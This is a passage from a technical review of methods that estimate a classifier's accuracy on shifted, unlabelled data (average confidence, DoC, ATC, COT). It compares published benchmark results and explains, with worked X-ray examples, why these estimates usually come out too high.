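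| Task | Unfitted DoC | Fitted DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 24.3 | 13.7 | 10.1 |
| Nonliving-26 | 29.9 | 18.1 | 19.4 |
| Entity-13 | 22.2 | 8.6 | 8.0 |
| Entity-30 | 24.7 | 12.3 | 10.2 |

Fitting a line removed between 39% and 61% of unfitted DoC's error, using mostly corruptions generated by a program from images that already had labels. Errors of 9 to 18 points remained, and Garg and colleagues present this as a failure of regression, since a line fitted on one kind of shift did not carry over to another. The reduction is still a strong reason for someone committed to DoC to fit a line.

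ATC's advantage over fitted DoC in this test is less certain than it looks. Fitted DoC did better on Nonliving-26, although the paper states that ATC continued to outperform it. ATC's errors in this table are also smaller than in the main results, where they averaged 14.5 points on Living-17, 20.1 on Nonliving-26, 10.3 on Entity-13 and 14.3 on Entity-30 over four runs. Fitted DoC's errors in this table are below all four of those averages. The paper doesn't explain why ATC's errors differ between the two sets of results, and it doesn't give averages over several runs for fitted DoC, so the two methods may be about equally good on unseen subtypes.

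### Does temperature scaling help AC?

Kivimäki and colleagues point out that studies disagree on whether temperature scaling helps AC. Guillory and colleagues found that it did not, while Garg and colleagues found that it helped almost everywhere. The two studies differ in their models, some of their datasets and how they handle targets that contain only some of the classes.

The datasets are unlikely to be the main reason. All four of Garg and colleagues' natural ImageNet targets also appear in the 2021 study, and both studies used ImageNet-C. On those four targets, Garg and colleagues' DenseNet gained 12 points from temperature scaling, and on corruptions it gained 16.

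The restriction to shared classes doesn't explain much either. On targets with fewer classes, Guillory and colleagues did not rescale the shared classes' probabilities. Garg and colleagues avoided the issue by training separate models on only the 200 classes of ImageNet-Rendition, and temperature scaling reduced AC's error on the natural targets for those models from 22.1 to 8.6 points. It also helped their 1,000-class models, which needed no restriction. A temperature above 1 also usually moves some probability to the absent classes, which lowers the estimate further when the shared classes' probabilities aren't rescaled. That would reduce an overestimate, so the restriction should not have made temperature scaling useless.

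The difference in models matters more. Guillory and colleagues used standard ImageNet networks and three trained for robustness. Garg and colleagues took pretrained networks, replaced the last layer with a randomly initialized one, and trained them for ten more epochs (passes through the data). Their DenseNet had a source gap of at least 11 points, because the errors of AC and DoC on corruptions differ by that much. For Guillory and colleagues' models, the same difference was only 3.2 to 3.4 points on corruptions and 1.5 on natural shifts. Temperature scaling mainly removes overconfidence on source data, and these models had much less of it.

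The errors fit this explanation. After scaling, Garg and colleagues' AC was off by 6.0 points on natural shifts and 8.5 on corruptions. In the 2021 study, AC without scaling was off by 7.5 to 9.2 points on the same kinds of shift. Scaling therefore brought AC's error on Garg and colleagues' models to roughly the level it had on the 2021 study's models without scaling.

A small source gap explains why scaling would help the 2021 models only a little, but not why it would fail to help them at all. Some of the robust models may have been underconfident on source data. The best temperature for such a model is below 1, which raises every confidence and makes an overestimate of accuracy worse. This is a guess, because neither paper gives the temperatures or tested the other's models. Scaling the twelve networks of the 2021 study and reporting each one's source gap next to the change in error would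 easily settle the question.

In practice, the source gap is a good guide to how much temperature scaling will help. An analyst can expect a large improvement if the classifier is 10 points overconfident on held-out source data, but a small one at best if it is already close to calibrated.

### Medical images

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* compared the same estimators on classifiers trained with classes of very unequal size. In its versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the most common class has 100 times as many training images as the rarest. Its skin-lesion classifier was trained to distinguish seven diagnoses using one collection of photographs and tested on seven collections from other institutions, which is close to the case of the new hospital.

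The paper also covers segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a scan. The usual score is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their sizes. One can estimate it from the same softmax probabilities. The table gives the average absolute error for both kinds of task.

| Task and targets | Quantity estimated | AC | AC after scaling | Unfitted DoC | ATC |
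|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced CIFAR-10, 95 corruptions | Accuracy | 32.6 | 6.5 | 11.7 | 4.1 |
| Unbalanced CIFAR-100, 95 corruptions | Accuracy | 46.7 | 6.1 | 9.0 | 4.2 |
| Skin lesions, 7 other collections | Accuracy | 20.8 | 11.0 | 15.3 | 8.3 |
| Heart scans, 4 other sites | Dice | 15.9 | 13.8 | 15.5 | 7.8 |
| Prostate scans, 5 other collections | Dice | 18.9 | 16.0 | 18.8 | 5.2 |
| Brain lesions, 12 other scanners | Dice | 51.8 | 49.3 | 51.7 | 40.5 |

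In this paper, the temperature is chosen so that average confidence equals accuracy on source data, and DoC uses the original confidences. Both methods therefore remove the same gap between average confidence and accuracy on source data, one by scaling and the other by subtraction. Scaling's error was 3 to 5 points smaller on all three classification tasks, which agrees with Garg and colleagues' results.

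On skin lesions, the error after scaling was still 11.0 points on average, and it varied widely between the seven collections. Using a separate DoC correction for each predicted class reduced the error only from 15.3 to 15.1 points. The paper's best method, an ensemble of several calibrated estimators, was off by 3.9 points.

Neither temperature scaling nor DoC improved the estimates much for segmentation. In a scan where a lesion covers 1% of the pixels, a network that finds no lesion is still 99% accurate, but its Dice coefficient for the lesion is zero. Matching confidence to accuracy therefore mostly adjusts confidence on the background and leaves the estimate for the lesion nearly unchanged. Fitting a separate DoC correction for each class to the Dice coefficient, rather than to accuracy, reduced the error on heart scans from 15.5 to 2.4 points. On brain lesions, the error fell only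 from 51.7 to 33.9 points, which is still far too high for clinical use.

The paper reports that estimates from the uncorrected confidences were consistently higher than the true performance, for classification and segmentation alike.

### Confidence compared with the spread of predictions

*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* tests how closely a measure follows accuracy across many target datasets. For each network, it fits a line relating the measure to true accuracy and reports $R^2$, the share of the variation in accuracy that the line explains. Averaged over networks trained on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and a set of bird photographs, $R^2$ was 0.863 for AC, 0.865 for DoC and 0.891 for ATC.

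The nuclear norm had the highest average, 0.984. It is the sum of the singular values of a matrix in which each row holds the softmax probabilities for one target input. It is large when the predictions are both confident and spread over many classes, so a network that confidently assigns most images to a few classes scores high on AC but low on the nuclear norm.

As with the correlations in the 2021 study, a high $R^2$ here shows only that some line fits, not that the estimation error is small. A measure that is always 20 points too high could still have an $R^2$ of 1. The tiny difference between AC and DoC also has no practical meaning. For a single network, the unfitted DoC estimate is AC minus a constant, so the two must have exactly the same $R^2$ on an ordinary scale. Any difference presumably arises because the paper stretches the scale near 0% and 100% before fitting the line.

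For ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, the $R^2$ of AC was 0.543 on ImageNet-C but 0.969 on another set of corruptions, which takes the three-dimensional layout of the scene into account. The network was the same in both tests, so a close relation between confidence and accuracy on one set of corruptions may not hold on another. A line fitted to DoC on one set may therefore estimate accuracy poorly on another.

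AC and DoC had one advantage over the nuclear norm, which was that they still followed accuracy closely when some classes were much rarer than others in the target data. The nuclear norm became less reliable once the rarest class had less than 40% as many images as the most common one, because predictions concentrated in a few classes can then be correct, as in a hospital where most patients are healthy.

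The paper also reports how well each measure ranks different networks on the same target. Here the DoC and AC rankings can differ, because each network has its own source gap. Averaged over six ImageNet targets, the rank correlation with true accuracy was 0.809 for AC and 0.935 for DoC. On ImageNet-V2 alone, it was 0.709 for AC and 0.988 for DoC. Much of that gain probably comes from the source accuracy in the DoC formula, since Recht and colleagues found that all their models lost a similar amount of accuracy on ImageNet-V2.

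On three datasets with shifts from practical applications, DoC did slightly worse than AC, with a correlation of 0.547 against 0.567. On one of them, Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue slides, the correlation was only 0.192 for AC and 0.046 for DoC, so a hospital could not use either one to choose among several tumour classifiers.

### Radar

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested AC and DoC on radar data, where both had large errors. The classifiers, called detectors, decide whether a radar echo from the sea contains a target, such as a ship or a buoy, or only clutter from the waves. The data come from one coastal radar in China, which recorded 71 sessions over three days as the sea state changed. Zang and colleagues trained eight detectors, each on one session,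 and tested each on the other 70.

In the two-class version, AC had an error of 32.2 points, DoC 31.5 and ATC 27.1. In the five-class version, where the detectors also had to tell four types of target apart, the errors rose to 38.3, 35.1 and 31.8 points. The paper's own best method had an error of 2.2 points with two classes and 6.2 with five.

These numbers aren't directly comparable with the other errors in this section, because Zang and colleagues grouped the sessions by the detector's true error rate and weighted each group equally. Suppose an estimator is off by 2 points on 90 easy sessions and by 50 points on 10 hard ones. Its ordinary MAE is 6.8 points, but weighting the two groups equally raises it to 26. The measure suits a radar operator, who most needs a warning in the few sessions when the detector fails, but it makes AC and DoC look worse than they would on a typical session.

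The new method also uses information that AC and DoC don't. It compares the detector's output with the shares of targets and clutter in the training data, and assumes that these shares stay about the same. That is reasonable for a radar monitoring one stretch of sea for three days. The assumption would be wrong at a hospital where pneumonia suddenly became more common, and the method could then indicate a loss of accuracy that hadn't occurred.

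The paper's scatter plots show that confidence-based estimates could be reasonably accurate in sessions where the detector made few mistakes. But AC, DoC and ATC all tended to greatly underestimate the error rate when it made many, because it remained confident while mistaking clutter for ships or ships for clutter.

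## Why the estimates come out too high

Nothing in the formulas for AC and DoC favours high estimates. Both overestimate accuracy because a classifier's overconfidence gap usually grows when the data shift. The usual explanation for this growth combines four claims:

- Under shift, confidence falls less than accuracy does.
- Training and temperature scaling constrain confidence only where there are source data.
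- Taking the largest probability turns random errors in the probabilities into extra confidence.
- AC compares the classifier's outputs with its own predicted labels instead of the true ones.

That confidence falls too little is an observation about real networks. The rest are possible causes, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### Confidence falls less than accuracy

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran an early large comparison of confidence scores under shift. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, and tested each on 80 corrupted versions of its test set (16 types of corruption at five strengths). They also trained a network on Criteo, a dataset for predicting clicks on online advertisements, and created a shift by replacing some categorical entries with random ones.

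The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) in percent. The quartiles are over the shifted versions of each dataset, so a quarter of the versions had an ECE above the last figure.

| Data | Confidence from | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One network | 5.7 | 12.7 | 28.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | One network, temperature-scaled | 2.2 | 4.9 | 18.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble of ten | 3.1 | 3.7 | 11.0 |
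| ImageNet | One network | 5.7 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| ImageNet | One network, temperature-scaled | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| ImageNet | Ensemble of ten | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| Criteo | One network | 4.1 | 9.7 | 13.5 |
| Criteo | One network, temperature-scaled | 5.5 | 11.3 | 14.9 |
| Criteo | Ensemble of ten | 4.4 | 10.0 | 14.1 |

A temperature chosen on source data therefore still helped on corrupted images, but it helped less as the corruptions became stronger. On Criteo, it made calibration worse.

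ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so these figures alone don't show that the networks were overconfident. The effect of temperature scaling suggests that they were. For image networks like these, the temperature is usually above 1, which lowers every confidence, and scaling reduced the ECE on the corrupted images at all three quartiles. If the networks had mostly been underconfident on those images, lowering their confidence would have raised the ECE. This reasoning doesn't apply to Criteo, where scaling raised the ECE.

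Later benchmarks of AC measure the overconfidence gap more directly, because AC's absolute error is the size of the gap. After temperature scaling, Lu and colleagues found an average gap of 8.5 points on natural ImageNet shifts, 10.3 on ImageNet corruptions and 27.6 on the unseen subtypes of Entity-30. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* also shows the direction of the gap, since accuracy fell much further than confidence on three datasets.

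Rosenfeld and Garg plotted the estimates of three earlier methods against true accuracy on many benchmarks. The estimates were usually too high, and the overestimate grew as the true accuracy fell. This is partly because an estimate has less room to be too low when accuracy is low. If a classifier is right on only 5% of images, for example, the estimate can be at most 5 percentage points too low. But the overestimates on milder shifts need another explanation.

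### What training leaves open

The training loss is averaged over images from the first hospital, so it penalises the X-ray classifier for confident mistakes on those images but not on images that only the new hospital produces. Two networks could have the same loss and the same confidence on every source image, but very different confidences on the new ones. Temperature scaling adds a single parameter, which is also chosen on source data.

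Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved an extreme version of this. A ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and many networks apply it after most of their layers. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each one, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

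As $\alpha$ grows, the scaled input $\alpha x$ eventually enters one region and stays there, because the regions are convex and finite in number. From then on, the logits change at constant rates. Unless two classes have the same rate, the gap between the top logit and the others grows without limit, and the confidence approaches 1.

Suppose the two logits in the last region are $0.3\alpha + 1$ and $0.1\alpha + 2$. At $\alpha = 10$ they are 4 and 3, which gives a confidence of 0.73. At $\alpha = 30$ they are 10 and 5, and the confidence is 0.993. A temperature of 2 halves the gap between the logits, so the confidence reaches 0.993 at $\alpha = 55$ instead of 30. No fixed temperature prevents the confidence from approaching 1 as $\alpha$ grows.

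The theorem holds for almost every direction and requires only that no two classes have identical linear parts in any region, which is nearly always true of a trained network. Preventing the effect requires a different kind of network, and *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a specially constructed extra class is enough. Far from the data, this class dominates the original ones.

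### Does the theorem apply to blurred photographs?

Hein and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so $\alpha$ can't grow without limit. They tested the same construction anyway. For a CIFAR-10 network, the median factor by which they had to multiply random noise to reach 99.9% confidence was about 8. When they forced the pixel values back into the permitted range, the network still had a confidence above 95% on 99.9% of the images. So very high confidence is possible within the limits, but these images consist mostly of saturated pixels and don't look like blurred photographs.

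Their results on other datasets are closer to practice. The same network had a mean confidence of 95% on its own test set, 80% on photographs of house numbers, 76% on CIFAR-100 and 83% on smoothed noise. Its confidence on the unfamiliar images was high, but lower than on its own test set, and confidence also falls on ordinary corruptions. The theorem describes confidence that rises towards 1, so it doesn't explain why confidence falls too little in these cases.

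An experiment in the same paper suggests that the two problems are largely separate. Hein and colleagues retrained the network to give every class the same probability on noise images, including the most confidently classified noise image they could find near each one. Its mean confidence fell from 83% to 10% on noise and from 80% to 26% on house numbers. On CIFAR-100 it stayed at 76%, and on photographs of classrooms it rose from 74% to 75%. Removing overconfidence far from the data did not reduce confidence on ordinary photographs of unfamiliar things. Blurred or noisy versions of familiar images are even closer to the training data, so the theorem is unlikely to explain why AC overestimates accuracy on them.

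### Old and new images with the same confidence

A condition proved by Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, is more useful for inputs close to the source data. Assume a covariate shift, so that any given image is as likely to show pneumonia at either hospital. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that the prediction for image $x$ is correct. The accuracy at confidence $s$ is then the same on source and target if and only if

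$$\mathbb{E}_S[\eta(x) \mid s] = \mathbb{E}_T[\eta(x) \mid s]$$

Each side is the average of $\eta(x)$ over the images that receive confidence $s$. The condition follows almost directly from the definitions, but it shows where calibration can fail.

Suppose that at the first hospital, 90% of the images with confidence 0.9 come from a fixed scanner, and the classifier is right on 95% of them. The other 10% come from a portable scanner, and the classifier is right on 45% of those. Its overall accuracy on these images is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90, so it is perfectly calibrated at this confidence level. At the new hospital, half of the images with confidence 0.9 come from a portable scanner. The accuracy there is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.70, but the confidence is still 0.9.

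Only the proportions have changed; the kinds of images and their diagnoses are the same. The analyst can't detect the problem from the labelled source data unless someone checks the images from the portable scanner separately. Temperature scaling can't fix the problem either, because images with the same logits have the same confidence at any temperature.

Dong and colleagues also show, and emphasise, that a covariate shift need not damage calibration. The condition also doesn't determine whether the classifier will be overconfident or underconfident when calibration fails. If the classifier had been right on 99% of the portable scanner's images, more of those images would have made it underconfident. Confidence can be wrong on new inputs because nothing constrains it there, but that doesn't explain why it is usually too high.

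### How the maximum turns noise into confidence

Taking the largest probability biases the estimate upward. Suppose some X-rays from the new hospital are so blurred that pneumonia and healthy are equally likely, but the classifier picks one of the two at random and gives it a probability of 0.8. Its average confidence on these images is then 0.8, while its accuracy is about 0.5.

The probability of pneumonia averages 0.5 over these images, which is correct because the errors in the individual probabilities cancel. But AC averages only the larger of the two class probabilities, which is 0.8 for every image. Half the predictions are right, so AC is 30 points too high. Its errors don't cancel because the larger probability is too high for every image.

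In general, for probabilities $p_k$ that vary at random,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k p_k\big] \;\ge\; \max_k \mathbb{E}[p_k]$$

The two sides are equal when the noise never changes which class has the highest probability. The next table compares three invented groups of images. In each group the classifier gives two different probabilities of pneumonia, each half the time, and their average is correct.

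| True probability of pneumonia | Classifier's probability | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 or 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 or 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

When the true probability of pneumonia is 0.6, the noise raises the mean confidence from 0.6 to 0.8. It also lowers the accuracy from 0.6 to 0.5, because the classifier picks the less likely class half the time. When the true probability is 0.9, the noise is harmless because the classifier always predicts pneumonia.

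Noise explains a growing gap only if it causes more errors on the target than on the source. If the source images were equally ambiguous and the classifier equally erratic on them, temperature scaling would already have lowered the confidence. There is some reason to expect more errors on the target, because a shift that weakens the evidence in an image also brings the classes closer together, so the same amount of noise can change the prediction.

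The ensembles of Ovadia and colleagues provide indirect evidence that some of the overconfidence comes from errors that differ between networks. An ensemble cancels such errors by averaging. If one network gives pneumonia a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2, the ensemble gives it 0.5. Compared with a single temperature-scaled network, an ensemble of ten reduced the upper-quartile ECE from 18.0% to 11.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 12.9% to 5.3% on ImageNet. The ensemble's extra size is probably not the reason, because single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated on medium and strong corruptions.

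On this evidence, noise could explain much of the miscalibration on corrupted images, but it can't explain all of it. The ensemble was still badly calibrated on the hardest versions of CIFAR-10, and on Criteo it was no better calibrated than a single network. Ten networks trained on the same data can share mistakes that averaging doesn't remove.

### AC and the classifier's own labels

Lu and colleagues use optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost, to explain why AC's estimates are too high. The classifier's output and the label are both lists with one number per class, and the label has a 1 for its class and 0 for the others. The cost of moving an output to a label is the largest difference between the two lists in any one position.

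The classifier gives the X-ray probabilities of 0.67 for pneumonia, 0.24 for collapsed lung and 0.09 for healthy. The label for pneumonia is (1, 0, 0), so the differences are 0.33, 0.24 and 0.09, and the cost is the largest of these, 0.33. The cost of moving the output to "collapsed lung" is 0.76, and to "healthy" it is 0.91. The cost is always one minus the probability of the label's class, because the other probabilities add up to that amount, so none of them can exceed it.

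The label with the lowest transport cost for any image is therefore the one the classifier predicts, and that cost is one minus the confidence. The average cost over all images is $1 - \mathrm{AC}$, the error rate that AC estimates. Lu and colleagues prove that moving the outputs to any other distribution of labels has at least as high a cost, so they call AC a very optimistic strategy.

Confidence Optimal Transport (COT) assigns the classifier's outputs to labels in the same proportions as in the source data. Suppose 30% of the patients at the first hospital have pneumonia. At the new hospital, the classifier labels 50 of 1,000 images "pneumonia" and 950 "healthy", each with a confidence of 0.9. AC estimates an error rate of 10%. COT requires 300 pneumonia labels, so it must reassign 250 of the "healthy" outputs to "pneumonia". Each of those counts as 0.9 of an error and each of the other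 750 images counts as 0.1, so the estimated error rate is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 30%.

COT's estimated error is never lower than AC's, whatever the class proportions. The paper also gives a lower limit for COT based on the pseudo-label shift, which is the distance between the predicted and true class proportions on the target. If 30% of the new hospital's patients have pneumonia and the classifier predicts it for 5%, the pseudo-label shift is 25 points. When source and target have the same class proportions, COT's estimated error is at least half this shift, however badly calibrated the classifier is. AC's estimate has no such lower limit.

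Neither result proves that AC underestimates the error rate, although Zang and colleagues conclude this from the lowest-cost result. A perfectly calibrated classifier's predicted labels also have the lowest transport cost, yet AC's estimate for that classifier is correct in expectation. If a classifier is always right but has a confidence of 0.6 on every image, AC estimates an error rate of 40% when the true rate is zero, and COT's estimate is at least as high.

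The true error rate is at least as large as the pseudo-label shift. In the example, the classifier predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients but 30% have it, so at least 25% of its labels must be wrong. If AC's estimated error is below the pseudo-label shift, as it is here at 10%, it must be too low. But the analyst can't make this comparison without knowing how many patients at the new hospital have pneumonia.

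Lu and colleagues found that AC's error increased with the pseudo-label shift on corrupted CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Zang and colleagues found the same on radar data. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory for this relation. Pseudo-label shift also can't fully explain the error. A classifier that mistakes 200 healthy patients for pneumonia cases and 200 pneumonia cases for healthy patients has no pseudo-label shift, but it can be as overconfident as any other.

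The benchmark results are better evidence that AC is too optimistic in practice. COT's estimates had a smaller average error than AC's in all sixteen usable comparisons (a seventeenth row mostly repeats another's figures, probably by mistake). COT's estimate of the classifier's error is never lower than AC's, so it can be more accurate only where AC's estimate was too low. AC must therefore have overestimated accuracy on at least some targets in every comparison, and usually by a lot. On ImageNet corruptions, the average estimation error was 10.3 points for AC and 3.2 for COT.

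COT's drawback is that it assumes class proportions stay the same. On CivilComments, a set of online comments in which they change, a version of COT with a threshold overestimated the error rate and was off by 4.7 points on average, compared with 1.5 for AC.

### A classifier that relies on a misleading feature

Garg and colleagues analyse a small model in which AC and DoC fail even though the confidences contain all the information needed to estimate accuracy. Each input has one reliable feature, which always indicates the correct class, and one spurious feature, which is only correlated with that class. The following version uses X-rays and invented numbers.

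The reliable feature is the density of a shadow on the lung. It ranges from 1 to 5 for patients with pneumonia and from −5 to −1 for healthy ones, with all values equally likely. The spurious feature is a marker that is +1 if the image comes from a portable scanner and −1 if not. Half the patients have pneumonia. The first hospital tends to use the portable scanner for its sickest patients, so the marker agrees with the diagnosis on 90% of that hospital's images.

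The classifier's score $z$ is the density plus three times the marker. It predicts pneumonia if $z$ is positive, with confidence $1/(1+e^{-|z|})$. Density alone would classify every image correctly, but Garg and colleagues cite earlier work showing that classifiers trained on finite samples typically also rely on the spurious feature.

When the marker agrees with the diagnosis, the absolute value of the score is between 4 and 8. The prediction is always right, and the mean confidence is 99.6%. When the marker disagrees, the score of a patient with pneumonia is between −2 and 2. Half of these predictions are wrong, but the mean confidence is still 71.7%.

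At other hospitals, the marker may agree with the diagnosis less often. The table shows the effect, with errors in percentage points.

| Marker agrees | Accuracy | AC | Error of AC | Unfitted DoC estimate | Error of unfitted DoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (source) | 95.0% | 96.8% | +1.8 | 95.0% | 0 |
| 70% | 85.0% | 91.2% | +6.2 | 89.4% | +4.4 |
| 50% | 75.0% | 85.6% | +10.6 | 83.9% | +8.9 |
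| 10% | 55.0% | 74.5% | +19.5 | 72.7% | +17.7 |

The classifier is 21.7 points overconfident on images where the marker disagrees. At the first hospital, these are only a tenth of images, so the overall gap is small. As they become more common, the gap grows in proportion. This is the same mechanism as in the two-scanner example, and it is also a covariate shift, because the density still determines the diagnosis.

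Temperature scaling helps only a little. A temperature of 1.4 makes average confidence (AC) equal the accuracy at the first hospital, but where the marker agrees on 50% of images, it is still 7.3 points too high.

ATC estimates the accuracy correctly in every row. Its threshold is 73.1% because 5% of source images have a confidence below that, which matches the source error rate. Where the marker agrees half the time, 25% of images fall below the threshold, which is the true error rate. Garg and colleagues prove that this works for any such classifier that gives the reliable feature positive weight, although it can fail if the range of that feature changes. So the confidences can be used to count the difficult images, but AC estimates 71.7% accuracy on those images when the classifier is right on only half of them.

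### Why subtracting the source gap isn't enough

The error of unfitted DoC is the amount by which the overconfidence gap grows from source to target. Subtracting the source gap removes overconfidence present before the shift, but the mechanisms described here act mostly on the target, where more images come from groups on which the classifier is overconfident, or noise determines more of the predictions. Both effects are small in held-out source data.

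In the marker example, the source gap is 1.8 points. Where the marker agrees half the time, subtracting this gap reduces the error from 10.6 to 8.9 points. The remaining error comes from the gap's growth under shift. After temperature scaling, DoC barely improved on AC in the benchmark of Lu and colleagues, as in that of Garg and colleagues. Its error on the unseen subtypes of Entity-30 was 26.8 points, less than a point below AC's.

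### Why a line fitted on corruptions can be too shallow

A fitted line can correct for growth in the gap, provided the gap grows at the same rate on the fitting sets and the target. The rate is constant in the marker example, where accuracy falls by 1.79 points for each point that confidence falls, whatever the share of images on which the marker agrees. A line through the origin with that slope would be exactly right for every row of the table.

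An analyst who makes fitting sets by corrupting images would find a different slope. Suppose the analyst fades the images, which shrinks both features, and therefore every score, by 30%. Fading alone changes no predictions, but it lowers the average confidence by 1.9 points. If the analyst also replaces half of the markers with random ones, the marker agrees with the diagnosis on 70% of images. Accuracy then falls by 10 points and confidence by 8.3, which gives a slope of 1.2.

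At a new hospital where the marker agrees half the time and the images are not faded, confidence falls by 11.1 points. The fitted line predicts an accuracy drop of 13.5 points, but the true drop is 20, so the accuracy estimate is 6.5 points too high. The estimate from unfitted DoC is 8.9 points too high.

Real shifts may differ in the same way. Blur, fog and low contrast weaken the evidence in an image, so the logits move closer together and confidence falls along with accuracy. A sharp photograph of an unfamiliar breed of dog still has strong features, which may point to the wrong class. Accuracy would then fall more for each point of lost confidence than it does under blur or fog.

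This fits the slopes inferred from the 2021 ImageNet study, which were steeper for natural shifts than for corruptions. Garg and colleagues' plot of DoC estimates against true accuracy on Living-17 is a more direct comparison. In that plot, familiar and unseen subtypes lie along clearly different lines. The corruptions were the same for both, so the difference must come from the subtypes.

Neither study checked this explanation against the logits. If it is right, the gaps between the logits should be larger on misclassified sketches than on misclassified blurred photographs.

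## When the bias shrinks, vanishes or changes sign

AC and DoC have overestimated accuracy in most published tests, but they may not do so on a new dataset. Some shifts make both estimates too low. Some classifiers are underconfident even before the shift, and others stay close to calibrated on the target data, so AC is nearly right for them.

### The same images, two different accuracies

Garg and colleagues proved that the target accuracy can't be determined without assumptions about the shift. A small invented example shows why, and also shows that average confidence can err in either direction.

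Suppose every X-ray either shows a shadow on the lung or doesn't, and the classifier predicts pneumonia exactly when there is a shadow. At the first hospital, half the patients have pneumonia. A shadow appears on 90% of the X-rays of patients with pneumonia and on 30% of the X-rays of healthy patients, so the classifier is right 80% of the time. Patients with pneumonia account for 75% of the X-rays with a shadow, and healthy patients account for 87.5% of the X-rays without one. The classifier gives these numbers as its confidences, so it is perfectly calibrated at this hospital.

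At the new hospital, 36% of images show a shadow, compared with 60% at the first. Under a covariate shift, the probability of pneumonia given a shadow or no shadow is the same as before, and the accuracy is 0.36 × 0.75 + 0.64 × 0.875 = 83%. Under a label shift, pneumonia is rarer, but patients with and without it show shadows as often as before. A prevalence of 10% would produce 36% shadows, and the accuracy would be 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 72%. The table also includes a hospital where shadows are more common.

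| Images with a shadow | AC | Accuracy if covariate shift | Accuracy if label shift | Pneumonia prevalence if label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 83% | 83% | 72% | 10% |
| 60% (source) | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 84% | 77% | 77% | 88% | 90% |

If the cause is a label shift, AC is 11 points too high where pneumonia has become rarer and 11 points too low where it has become more common. Unfitted DoC gives the same estimates, because the source gap is zero.

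No other estimator can avoid this problem. With 36% shadows, the accuracy is 72% under one explanation and 83% under the other, so any single estimate is wrong under at least one of them. If there is no limit on how the diagnoses can change, the accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

The general proof works the same way. Suppose the known data and the assumptions allow two possibilities for $p(y \mid x)$ on the target. Take a two-class classifier that, wherever the two differ, predicts the class that is less likely under the first than under the second. This classifier makes more errors under the first, although the inputs are identical. The data and assumptions therefore determine the accuracy of every classifier only if they allow a single $p(y \mid x)$. Anyone who knew $p(y \mid x)$ could also write down the best possible classifier, so determining every classifier's accuracy and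 finding the best classifier are equally hard.

Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a covariate shift and a label shift between two bell curves. They state that every classifier's accuracy differs between the two shifts, but this is too strong, because the last step of their calculation has a wrong sign. In the X-ray example, if shadows appeared on 80% of pneumonia images and 20% of healthy ones, the accuracy would be 80% under either explanation. The impossibility result still holds, because it needs only one classifier whose accuracies differ.

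### Simulations in which AC works

In the X-ray example, AC is exactly right under covariate shift because the confidence matches the true probability for each kind of image. Kivimäki and colleagues rely on this kind of calibration in their proofs, and they simulated how AC performs when calibration is exact and when it is only approximate.

In a simulation, confidences were drawn from a mixture of high, middling and low values, and each prediction was marked correct with probability equal to its confidence, so the predictions were calibrated by construction. Making high confidences rarer lowered the accuracy from 89.7% to 83.8%. AC remained right on average, while ATC increasingly underestimated the accuracy.

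With the simulation's published settings, ATC's threshold is about 0.80. Half of the middling predictions are correct, but about 90% of them fall below the threshold and are counted as errors, which is too many. On source data, mistakes above the threshold, which ATC counts as correct, balance this exactly. When the middling group grows from 8% to 15% of predictions, they no longer balance it, and ATC estimates an accuracy of about 80.6%, which is 3 points too low.

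The second experiment used seven common classifiers, none of them neural networks, to sort points with two features into two classes. A fixed rule gave the probability of each class at every point, so the shift was purely covariate. In the training data, 20% of the points were hard, meaning the rule left their class uncertain. Kivimäki and colleagues raised this share in steps to 60%. In one version, a straight line separated the classes, and in the other, one class lay along a circle.

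They calibrated each classifier on separate source data and estimated its accuracy on 1,000 batches of 500 points. The table shows some of the results for the strongest shift, after calibration. The last three columns are mean absolute errors in percentage points, and the calibration error is an ECE with bins that hold equal numbers of points.

| Classes separated by | Classifier | Accuracy without shift | Accuracy with shift | Calibration error | AC | DoC | ATC |
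|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | LightGBM | 91.7% | 88.6% | 0.6% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 6.2 |
| Line | Random forest | 90.2% | 86.4% | 3.0% | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Line | Nearest neighbours | 91.1% | 87.5% | 2.8% | 2.6 | 2.9 | 13.2 |
| Circle | LightGBM | 92.2% | 86.9% | 1.1% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| Circle | Random forest | 90.6% | 84.4% | 4.1% | 1.5 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Circle | Naive Bayes | 80.1% | 51.8% | 16.2% | 15.4 | 15.4 | 14.2 |
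| Circle | Logistic regression | 80.1% | 51.8% | 27.2% | 26.8 | 26.7 | 43.9 |

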